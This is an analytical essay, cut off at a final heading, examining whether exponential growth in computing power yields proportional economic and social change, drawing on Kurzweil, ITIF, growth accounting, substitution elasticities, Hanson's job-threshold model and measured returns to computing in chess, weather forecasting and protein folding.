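# Whether exponential growth in computing power brings proportional social change: the record of past technologies

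## The claim and how social change is measured

Computing power is the number of calculations that a machine, a firm or an economy can perform in a given time. For many decades, the amount a dollar buys has grown at a steady rate, roughly doubling every few years. Many writers have inferred that the effects of computing on output, jobs and daily life must grow at a similar pace. Others, including many economists, think this inference fails because what machines can do is not a measure of what people get out of them.

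The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Much of his evidence concerned computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this acceleration to feedback, in which each generation of tools helps engineers build the next and better tools attract more money. By the same reasoning, he expected the economy's growth rate to double about every decade.

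In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, disputed the claim in *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating—Because You’ve Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*. It granted that hardware had improved remarkably but denied that doubling hardware performance doubles innovation. A computer that is twice as fast is better but not twice as valuable, because it still does what the old one did, only somewhat faster in some applications.

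ITIF also offered evidence that change in general had not sped up. US patents grew by only 3.8% a year from 2006 to 2015, productivity growth was very low in both the United States and Europe, and the early twentieth century had seen at least as much upheaval as the present (American motor vehicle production rose from 4,192 in 1900 to 3.6 million in 1923). The patent figure is weak support, because 3.8% annual growth means doubling in under 19 years, and a patent count gives trivial and great inventions the same weight. The argument about value would hold even if the pace of change were rising.

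In a 2005 comment at Econlib, the economist Barkley Rosser wrote that even if the rate of innovation doubles, productivity growth need not, since research may have decreasing returns.

Kurzweil's claim is also hard to reconcile with the past. In *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Edward Felten calculated that a doubling every ten years, or growth of about 7% a year, implies that humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Felten had to guess what "progress" meant (he took it to be knowledge, understanding or well-being), and this lack of a clear definition is a large part of the problem. Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", but there is no agreed way to count them.

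### Moore's law and computing power per dollar

Much of the argument relies on Moore's law, which covers less than people often assume. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for years between 1959 and 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. This number doubled every 12 months, and he extended the line to predict 65,000 components per chip in 1975. That year he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years (*General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*, 2024), the version people now cite.

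The quantity that doubles is the number of components on a chip. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that this number matters to computer users only through its effect on the speed and cost of computing. Computing power per dollar also depends on how fast the chip runs, how well its design uses the extra transistors, and what the chip costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of language models, assumes that when transistor density doubles every two years, the price of equal performance halves every two years. This is true only if the price of a chip stays constant and performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

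Transistor counts and performance per dollar can grow at different rates. Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that transistor counts were doubling closer to every three years, according to EMSNow's *Intel’s CEO says Moore’s Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 49% a year (range 36% to 66%) in AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The growth came in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chips, and the performance figures are theoretical peaks from specification sheets.

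Total computing power grows even faster because spending is rising too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

### What "proportional" could mean

If C is computing power and E is its effect on society, measured in any unit, then "proportional" in the strict sense means E = kC, where k is a constant. The effect grows by the same percentage as computing power, which would be 49% a year at Epoch's rate. A looser version is a power law, E = kCᵃ, with the exponent a below 1. The effect then still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

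In a different relation, E = k + b × log₂C, each doubling of computing power adds the same amount, b, to the effect. Exponential growth in computing power then makes the effect grow linearly. There may also be no fixed relation, and extra computing power may do little for years until some other invention or a change in business practice makes it useful.

The gap between these is very large. Suppose the effect starts at 100 and computing power doubles ten times, which would take 17 years at Epoch's pace.

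| Relation | Effect after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Same percentage growth | 102,400 |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | 200 |
| Equal steps of 5 per doubling | 150 |
| No fixed relation | Not predictable from computing power |

The exponent of 0.1 follows from Kurzweil's own numbers. If speed per dollar doubles every year and progress doubles every ten years, ten doublings of computing power go with one doubling of progress. He never claimed that a computer twice as fast is twice as valuable, so ITIF's best argument is stronger against the popular version of his thesis than against his own. He and ITIF disagree mainly about whether progress is accelerating at all.

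Other studies of particular fields have found progress that was less than proportional to growth in computing power. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) reports that several measures of progress in AI grow exponentially, but far more slowly than a doubling every two years. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten leaned towards the view that exponential growth in computing power brings equal steps of progress, citing computer chess ratings, which rose along nearly a straight line for thirty years. Such findings depend on the unit of measurement. A logarithmic scale turns steady percentage growth into equal steps, so interpreting the results requires knowing what a point on the scale represents.

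### Four measures of effect

**Labor productivity**, or output per hour worked, has a long official record and permits a rough test of Kurzweil's economic forecast. According to his essay, the Federal Reserve then considered growth of 3.5% a year safe for the US economy. If the underlying rate had doubled each decade, it would have reached about 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and nearly 20% by 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which relays official figures, reports that output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Labor productivity in that sector grew by 1.5% a year over the business cycle of 2007 to 2019, and has grown by 2.2% a year since.

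Kurzweil had already argued that the statistics miss improvements in quality. He cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that existing goods improve by 1.5% a year, while official statisticians allowed for 0.5%. Adding the missing percentage point raises productivity growth for 2007 to 2019 from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. That is a big correction by the standards of economics, but growth is still far below his forecast.

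Labor productivity has other limitations. The series leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, household employees and farms, according to the official note reproduced by DatasetIQ. A free online service adds little to it, however much people use it. Labor productivity also doesn't show who gains. Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figures are also revised after publication. Early in 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces them, revised its estimates of hours worked, and growth for the current cycle went from 2.0% to 2.2%. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

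**Multifactor productivity**, called total factor productivity in official US releases, is the part of output growth left after accounting for growth in capital and labor. In Project Syndicate's *Two Myths About Automation*, the economist Barry Eichengreen described it as the best summary measure of the pace of technical change and noted that it had stagnated across the advanced economies since 2005. But because it is a remainder, it includes any errors in measuring output, capital or hours. It also misses much of the benefit firms get from buying cheap computers. When an insurer fills its offices with computers, statisticians record the insurer's gain mostly as capital deepening, meaning more capital per hour worked.

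**Consumer surplus** is the most that users would pay for a good, or the least they would accept to give it up, minus what they do pay. It can include the value of a free map or search engine, which productivity figures mostly miss. But it has to be inferred from surveys, experiments or estimated demand curves. It also gives more weight to a rich user's answer than to a poor user's, and it leaves out harm to third parties.

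**Jobs displaced** are jobs that people lose because a machine takes over the work. The count omits new jobs elsewhere and changes within the jobs that survive. Kurzweil himself expected automation to eliminate the least skilled jobs and create better-paid ones requiring the most skill. It is also hard to establish whether a machine caused a job loss. The official US survey for September 2026, as reported by The Tribune, counted 5.3 million departures from jobs, including 3.4 million resignations and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, but these totals don't separate out the departures that involved a machine.

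### Growth accounting and quality-adjusted prices

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into contributions from each input. An input's contribution equals its income share (the fraction of all income in the economy that it earns) times its growth rate:

contribution of input i = sᵢ × gᵢ

Here s is the income share and g is the growth rate. Multifactor productivity growth is output growth minus the sum of the contributions.

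Income shares serve as the weights on the assumption that firms compete. Competing firms keep buying an input until the last unit adds just as much to output as it costs. The input's share of income then equals the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. In an invented example, if computers account for 2% of all income and the stock of computers grows by 30% a year, they contribute 0.02 × 30%, or 0.6 percentage points, to annual growth. If computers bring benefits that their owners cannot charge for, the income share understates their contribution, and the rest is counted in multifactor productivity.

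The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) applies the method every year. Of the growth in US labor productivity in 2025, it attributed 0.9 percentage points to capital deepening, 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to multifactor productivity. Multifactor productivity had contributed 1.5 points in 2024. Technical progress is unlikely to have nearly halved in a year, so single years deserve little weight.

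To apply the formula to computers, statisticians need to know how fast the quantity of computers grows. Counting machines would miss the large improvements from one generation to the next, so they divide spending by a quality-adjusted price, which treats a doubling of power at the same price as a halving of the price. Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips, the P100, launched in 2016, and the recent GB300. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 97%.

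The result depends on how quality is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of reaching a given test score with a language model. It finds that for leading models this price falls by a factor of five to ten each year, far faster than the price of chip performance. Better algorithms and economic forces account for part of the fall.

An adjustment based on raw performance assumes that twice the performance is worth twice as much, which ITIF denies. Statistical agencies can avoid part of this problem by estimating what buyers pay for each feature at a given date, but a market price reflects only what the feature was worth to the buyer who was just barely willing to pay for it.

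### Level effects and growth effects

A technology has a level effect if it raises output once, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. It has a growth effect if it raises the growth rate permanently. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a technology that raises growth to 3% for only ten years has a level effect, while one that raises it to 3% permanently has a growth effect.

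| Year | No new technology | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 30 | 181 | 200 | 243 |
| 50 | 269 | 297 | 438 |

With the level effect, output is about 10% higher after ten years and stays that much higher. With the growth effect, the gap keeps widening, to 34% after thirty years and 63% after fifty. Kurzweil went further than either case and forecast that the growth rate itself would keep doubling.

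The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so an economist who observed only that decade could not tell them apart, however good the data. US productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but the rise dates only from the end of 2019, and it is too recent to tell whether it fits either case or is a temporary fluctuation.

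## Why doubling computing power need not double its effects

The effect of a doubling depends on what people combine the computing power with. An office or factory also needs workers, buildings, materials and know-how, and a faster computer does not change these. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, an increase of nearly 27 doublings, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive. Five possible relations between computing power and its effects cover most of the debate. Some of them are almost indistinguishable over one doubling but differ enormously over 27.

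### A constant share of income

Write Y for output, C for computing power and X for all other inputs taken together. A standard starting point in economics is

Y = Cˢ × X¹⁻ˢ

where s is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If firms compete, s equals the income share of computing. With the other inputs unchanged, each doubling of computing power multiplies output by 2ˢ. If computing earns 0.6% of all income, 2^0.006 is 1.0042, so a doubling raises output by about 0.4%.

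Ten doublings of computing power, a 1,024-fold increase, raise output by 4.2%. A 100-million-fold increase raises it by 12%. Doubling output through computing power alone would take 167 doublings of computing power, or more than 280 years if it doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips.

This is the power law from the earlier table, with the income share as its exponent. If computing power grows by 49% a year, it adds only about 0.24 percentage points to economic growth, but it does so every year as long as the income share stays constant.

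The economist Joseph Zeira used the same form in a well-known 1998 model of automation. As Aghion, Jones and Jones describe it, output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a fixed power, and the powers add up to 1. People do each task until it is automated. Because the powers are fixed, each task's share of income never changes, however cheap the task becomes.

### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

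Computing's share of income stays constant only if buyers purchase twice as much computing when its price halves, so that their spending doesn't change. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity of an input rises relative to the others when its relative price falls by 1%. At σ = 1, spending holds steady. At σ = 0.5, halving the price raises the quantity by only 41% and spending falls by 29%, so computing's share of income shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

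An elasticity below 1 means that the other inputs are a bottleneck. The economist Jack Triplett gave an example in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998). People kept buying faster computers with more memory, but typing a letter on them took about as long as before, because the typist was often the bottleneck. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour and others could not.

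At σ = 0.5, faster computing affects output in the same way that speeding up one step affects a job done in sequence. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 2 minutes waiting for a computer. A computer twice as fast cuts the job to 99 minutes, so output per minute rises by 1.0%. After a second doubling the total gain is 1.5%, and after a third it is 1.8%. Even an infinitely fast computer could only eliminate the wait, which would cut the job to 98 minutes and raise output per minute by about 2%. About half of that maximum gain comes from the first doubling.

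In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti derive the general result. They divide all tasks into a group that machines will do with infinite productivity and a group that stays as it is. In their model, output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a weighted sum of the two groups' outputs, each raised to the same power. With σ below 1 this power is negative, so the term for the first group shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. Output then depends only on the unchanged group, whose weight they infer from its present income share. If the perfected tasks now have an income share of s, output rises by a factor of

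(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

For software, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 2% of the US economy, the gain is 0.7% at σ = 0.25, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75. If machines take over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume earns a third of all income, the gains are 14%, 50% and 238% respectively.

For small shares, the gain is small at all of these elasticities, reaching only 6% at the highest. For large shares, it depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, but now use 0.3, partly because a survey of studies on capital and labor found a mean of 0.3. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the gain from perfect cognitive machines from 50% to about 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%).

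Either gain would be permanent but would raise growth only while it was taking place. If the 50% gain took ten years, it would add about four percentage points a year to growth over that period.

The cap also holds only if computers stay confined to the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their multifactor productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines improving at the same rate. By this estimate, most of the gain from better machines came from using them for more tasks.

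The estimated loss is uncertain. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The estimate also depends on how fast tasks were automated, which Jones and Tonetti measured by having ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and label which ones machines did in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines improved faster than people by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, instead of at least 3.6, and the loss could be close to zero.

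### When computing can replace the other inputs

If σ is above 1, buyers more than double the quantity of computing they buy when its price halves, so spending on computing rises, and so does its share of income. Each doubling of computing power then raises output by a larger percentage than the one before, and output has no upper limit. In the table, output starts at 100, computing's share of income starts at 2%, and all other inputs stay fixed.

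| Doublings of computing power | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.0 | 101.4 | 101.5 |
| 10 | 102.0 | 115 | 134 |
| 20 | 102.0 | 132 | 371 |
| 30 | 102.0 | 152 | 5,900 |

After thirty doublings at σ = 1.25, 57% of all income goes to computing. As that share approaches 100%, the growth rate of output approaches that of computing power. So the popular inference of proportional change is right in one case, where computers can replace everything else that production needs. The first row of the table alone is not enough to rule that case out.

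In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus called this substitutability the key question. A singularity here is a point after which growth accelerates sharply. The economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*. In it, the labor force is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus drew six predictions from his model, but the best estimates had the opposite sign for four of them. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

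*Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes two of his tests as whether productivity growth accelerates and whether capital's share of income approaches 100%. Productivity growth was slowing when he wrote. It has since picked up in the United States, and labor's share has fallen to a record low. Both changes are in the direction he was looking for, though labor still receives more than half of output.

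### Equal steps

The logarithmic relation, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same amount, arises when each increase in a problem's size multiplies the work needed to solve it. Suppose a delivery firm must decide which of n optional stops to make, and its computer checks every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer twice as fast can handle one more stop in the same time. If the firm could handle 20 stops before, 100 million times the computing power would let it handle 46. A better algorithm could handle many more, but that gain would not come from the added computing power.

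If each doubling of computing power adds the same benefit, steady exponential growth in computing power raises the total benefit by the same amount each year, but by a shrinking percentage. The 21st doubling increases the total by 5%, and the 47th by 2.2%. Such gains have been measured in weather forecasting and chess.

Triplett used a logarithmic scale to answer the many economists and journalists who, in the 1990s, pointed to the large number of new products and concluded that the productivity statistics must be wrong. He argued that they should have been looking at the percentage rate of increase instead of counting new products. Suppose that all productivity growth comes from new products, that each one matters equally, and that an economy with 100 products adds 10 in a year. To keep productivity growing at the same rate, it must add 11 the next year and 12 the year after. After ten years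 it needs 26 new products a year, and after twenty about 67 (Triplett's text gives 62, apparently a slip).

If the economy kept adding 10 products a year instead, it would go from 100 products to 200 in ten years, and its growth rate would halve from 10% to 5%. People would keep seeing new products even as growth slowed. The logarithmic relation implies this pattern if each doubling of computing power brings a fixed number of inventions.

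Triplett's best illustration is the number of products in an average American grocery store, which rose from 2,200 in 1948 to 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the later period (10,000, compared with 6,800), but the growth rate fell from about 6.0% a year to 3.5%. The slowdown is clear, but smaller than Triplett suggested when he claimed that the increase had been over four times as great before 1972.

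He did not claim to have shown that innovation in general had slowed. Products differ in importance, and he thought nobody knew whether cheap Australian wine in the 1990s added more to what people could buy than fresh sea fish did when railways first brought it to the inland towns of Victorian England. But his argument does show that a growing number of new things is not evidence of faster progress.

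### Thresholds

For many jobs, more computing power may have no effect until a machine can do the whole job, after which the employer no longer needs the worker. The other four relations assume instead that a little more power always does a little more good. Hanson, of George Mason University, used this threshold in *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, to answer people who expected exponential progress in computing to cause a sudden wave of unemployment.

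Hanson supposes that computers can take over each kind of job once computing power passes a certain level, and that these levels follow a lognormal distribution. This means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The share of jobs that machines have taken over is then

F = Φ((log₁₀C − m) / d)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z, m is the value of log₁₀C at which half of all jobs have gone, and d is the standard deviation. Both m and d are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

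How quickly jobs disappear depends on the spread, d. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate, and d = 5, five years of progress covers a fifth of a standard deviation. About 8% of jobs then disappear in the five years around the median, and the middle 95% take a century. With the same growth in computing power but d = 0.5, five years of progress covers two standard deviations. In that case, 68% of jobs disappear in the five years around the median, and 95% in the ten years around it.

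Even with the wide spread, machines don't take jobs at a strictly constant rate. At d = 5, they take about 1% of jobs every five years when computing power is two standard deviations below the median, 5% at one standard deviation below, and 8% at the median. A reader made a similar objection in the comments at Overcoming Bias. The reply was that displaced workers move to the remaining jobs, so the percentage of workers who lose their jobs in any period should stay fairly constant in the middle of the distribution.

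If the computing power needed to automate each job follows a lognormal distribution, the risk of losing one's job rises as computing power grows. Assuming workers spread evenly over the jobs that remain, the risk of losing one's job within five years is about 6% when computing power is one standard deviation below the median requirement, 15% at the median and 26% at one standard deviation above. But this rise takes fifty years, during which computing power grows ten billion times, so Hanson's main point still holds that a gigantic increase in computing power can accompany a gradual loss of jobs.

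#### Whether most jobs need similar computing power

A more serious objection in the same comments is that the levels may not be spread widely. The commenter argued that perception and the control of movement take up a large part of the human brain, probably more than 5%. Evolution favored small brains that use little energy, so a machine probably can't do these things with far less computing power than the brain uses. Jobs that draw on all of these abilities would then need between 5% and 100% of a brain's computing power. That is a factor of 20, which computers would cross in six and a half years if their power grew tenfold every five years. If the range starts at 1%, crossing it would take ten years.

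The commenter added that as machines take the easier jobs, people will become concentrated in these harder ones, and perhaps already are. The commenter gave the idea a probability of at least 20%, which would be enough to take a rapid burst of automation seriously.

Hanson answered that the requirements of real jobs vary widely. Jobs that need more than a human brain don't get done, and many others need far less than a whole brain. He allowed that jobs might fall into two groups, a widely spread one that uses little of the brain and a narrowly clustered one that uses most of it. The rate of job loss might then jump as computers approached the requirements of the second group. He guessed that most jobs belong to the first.

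Even a small clump of jobs can cause a jump, however. Suppose that 80% of jobs have a spread of 5 and 20% have a spread of 0.5 around the same median. In successive five-year periods, machines would take 6%, 9%, 20%, 9% and 6% of the original jobs. The years before the jump would look like the steady progress Hanson expects.

In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson wrote that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate at which machines displaced jobs had held fairly steady. He inferred that jobs must be spread out rather evenly. But he offered no series of past displacement rates, and said later in the review that he would like to see one. The blog post had used bank tellers as its example, until a commenter pointed out that the number of tellers had not fallen as banks installed cash machines.

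Even if computing's effects had grown steadily so far, that would also be weak evidence about the later stages. A post at Econlib (2011) argued against Hanson's view that a long S-shaped curve can look like a straight line near the bottom. Hanson replied that he did expect a speedup and a sudden large effect within a century, but did not think it was close. So he and his critics disagree more about when that effect will come than about whether it will.

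Hanson's model may also leave out the main obstacle. One commenter thought self-driving cars probably needed a better understanding of the problem, not more computing power. Another listed software as a possible main driver of automation. If either is right, the level of computing power is a poor guide to the timing of automation. A reader also doubted that steady job losses would have steady social effects, since politics could change quickly once displaced workers made up enough of the population.

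### Evidence that would tell the relations apart

The relations leave different traces in the economy if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

| Relation | What each doubling adds | Income share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share (σ = 1) | The same percentage of output | Constant |
| Bottlenecks (σ below 1) | A shrinking percentage, with a cap on the total | Falls toward zero |
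| Easy substitution (σ above 1) | A growing percentage | Rises toward 100% |
| Equal steps | The same amount, so a falling percentage | Depends on what users pay for a step |
| Thresholds | As many jobs as lie at that level | Can jump when computers reach a clump |

The income share is the easiest of these to check because it compares dollars with dollars, so it depends less than most measures on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share in the United States rose in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, and they take the fall as evidence for an elasticity below 1. In their model, though, better machines lower the share and new uses for machines raise it, so the fall could reflect a temporary shortage of new uses. The share would have to keep falling through a period of rapid automation to establish that the elasticity is below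 1.

Each doubling of computing power adds as much as the last if its effects grow in equal steps, but about half as much if there is a bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and a small starting share for computing. Distinguishing the two patterns requires data on individual tasks over several doublings, measured in a unit that matters in itself, such as dollars saved.

Hanson bet $1,200 at 12 to 1 that labor's share of US income would not go below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 at 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of US output by then. Labor's share could fall if machines took over a large group of jobs, and spending on hardware could rise if machines could easily replace workers. Labor's share never came near 40%, which is evidence against machines having taken over a large group of jobs by 2025.

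The data Hanson wanted on past job losses would help show how widely the thresholds have been spread so far. Researchers could also record how much computing power machines needed when they first took over each job. If those amounts range over many factors of ten, his wide spread describes the jobs already gone. The remaining jobs would need separate estimates, because if many of them require similar amounts of computing power, the record would not show it until computers were nearly powerful enough to do them.

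## What more computing bought in weather forecasting, games and science

In a few fields, records of both computing power and performance go back far enough to show how much performance improved with each doubling of computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered such records for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at how much firms spent on computers, which is a poor measure of their power. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power directly and compared it with an established measure of success in each field.

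For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, they compared the number of positions a program could examine per second with its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. For Go programs since 1990, they used calculations per second and inferred ratings from the opponents' ranks and the handicaps. For weather, they compared the capacity of the supercomputers at NOAA, the US weather agency, with the average error in its temperature forecasts.

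Protein folding here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A score from 0 to 100 measures how closely the prediction matches the shape scientists found in the laboratory. The measure for oil is the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, adjusted because companies drill the easiest sites first.

| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Gain per doubling | Variation explained |
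|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 0.10°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to true shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | Drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear improvement, which is the equal-steps relation of the previous section.

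NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. That makes about eight tenfold increases between 1972 and 2017. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, they should have cut the error in three-day forecasts by 2.7°F. The error actually fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. Cutting it by one more degree would take about 1,000 times the computing power, or 17 years of growth at the same rate.

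The return is low in this case because each increase in detail multiplies the computing required. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leader in global forecasting, went from boxes 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times the computing power. Chess programs face a similar problem. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

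### How much of the improvement came from computing

Thompson and colleagues say that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. The percentages measure how closely performance followed the logarithm of computing power, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because both rose over time. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone predicts 98% of the variation in its logarithm. The year would therefore have predicted the fall in forecast errors almost as well as computing power did, and so would anything else that improved steadily, such as satellite observations.

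They reply that engineers in these fields run experiments. Before NOAA buys a bigger computer, it runs a model for longer than a real forecast would allow and checks whether the result improves. When IBM's engineers were planning the chess computer Deep Blue, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, close to the 242 in the table. Thompson added in an interview (Zewe 2022, *Q&A*) that NOAA's forecasts improve suddenly when it installs a new machine.

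Thompson and colleagues also tested whether jumps in computing power coincided with jumps in performance. In this test, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 0.33°F to 0.21°F for three-day forecasts, and they found no significant effect for forecasts four to seven days ahead. In chess, the estimated gain fell from 242 points to 93, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. The test is strict, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, but its results make the size of the effect much less certain than it appears in the first table.

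Better software contributed a lot in chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Yet their regression attributes only 12% of the improvement in chess to factors other than computing power, because hardware and software improved together and the method cannot separate them. Thompson acknowledged in the interview that users must keep redesigning their algorithms to benefit from faster machines. The 49% to 94% is best read as the joint contribution of computing power and the programming needed to exploit it.

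### Whether the gains are really linear

The answer depends on the unit, most obviously in chess. The Elo scale is itself logarithmic. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose two identical programs play each other, and one of them gets more computing power at 242 points per tenfold increase.

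| Computing advantage | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

With each increase of about tenfold in computing, the chess rating rises by the same amount and the odds quadruple, while the expected score levels off just below 100%. Someone who measured chess strength by the odds would find a power law with an exponent of 0.6 and might call the returns to computing fairly high.

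The result for weather means more because degrees aren't a logarithmic scale, but a power law fits the same data about as well. Thompson and colleagues found that a power law explains 92% of the variation in the three-day forecasts, compared with 94% for equal steps. For Go, the power law explains 63%, compared with 49% for equal steps. The percentages for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because one refers to performance and the other to its logarithm. Under the power law for weather, each doubling of computing power cuts the error by about 2.4%. Starting from 3.0°F, a further 1,000-fold increase would reduce the error to about 2.3°F, compared with 2.0°F under equal steps.

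The evidence for "linear" specifically is thin, but there is much stronger evidence that returns are far less than proportional, because the fitted exponents range from 0.02 to 0.11 and proportional growth would need an exponent of 1.

Neither degrees nor rating points measure what the improvement was worth. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but that figure covers all forecasts, and the value of another tenth of a degree of accuracy could be very different. A fruit grower benefits from it only on nights when the temperature may fall to freezing, while an electricity company may save a little every day.

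Accuracy can also be measured in days of warning. According to the fitted lines, making a five-day forecast as good as a three-day forecast takes about 700 times the computing power, or roughly 26 times for each extra day. If a city needs three days to evacuate, the third day of reliable warning may save far more lives than the second, even though each requires the same number of doublings in computing power.

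Spending on chess computers gives some indication of how much people valued stronger play. The cost of the leading machines peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since. Ratings kept rising, but after a computer had beaten the world champion, nobody seems to have thought a higher rating was worth paying for a supercomputer.

### AlphaFold and the structure of proteins

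AlphaFold, a series of systems from Google DeepMind, uses neural networks to predict protein structures. Thompson told Zewe that the growth in the systems' computing power predicted their improvements well, disagreeing with the frequent claim that AlphaFold's new method achieved what more computing power could not.

Data on the computing power used in protein folding are limited. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers from the field's main contest and could work out the computing power for only five systems, including two versions of AlphaFold. For the first version, they had to estimate it as four times that of a different program. AlphaFold also combined a new method with much more computing power, so its high scores would fall near the trend line relating scores to computing power whether the method or the computing power was responsible.

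A better test is in the appendix of the same paper. Rosetta@home, a project at the University of Washington, predicts protein shapes using tens of thousands of computers around the world. Its researchers ran the same software with more computing power to produce more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase in computing power added 0.3 points to the score, according to the regression table. The text of the appendix gives 3%, so one of the two figures is apparently a mistake.

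The five systems in the main analysis differ in computing power by a factor of 100,000, which corresponds to about 33 points at 6.7 points per tenfold increase. Rosetta's software would gain about 1.5 points from the same increase, or 15 if the text is right and means 3 points per tenfold increase. Either way, more computing without a new method would have produced less than half of the improvement. The new method probably needed the extra computing too, since training a large neural network requires a lot of computing power.

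### Weather models that learn from past weather

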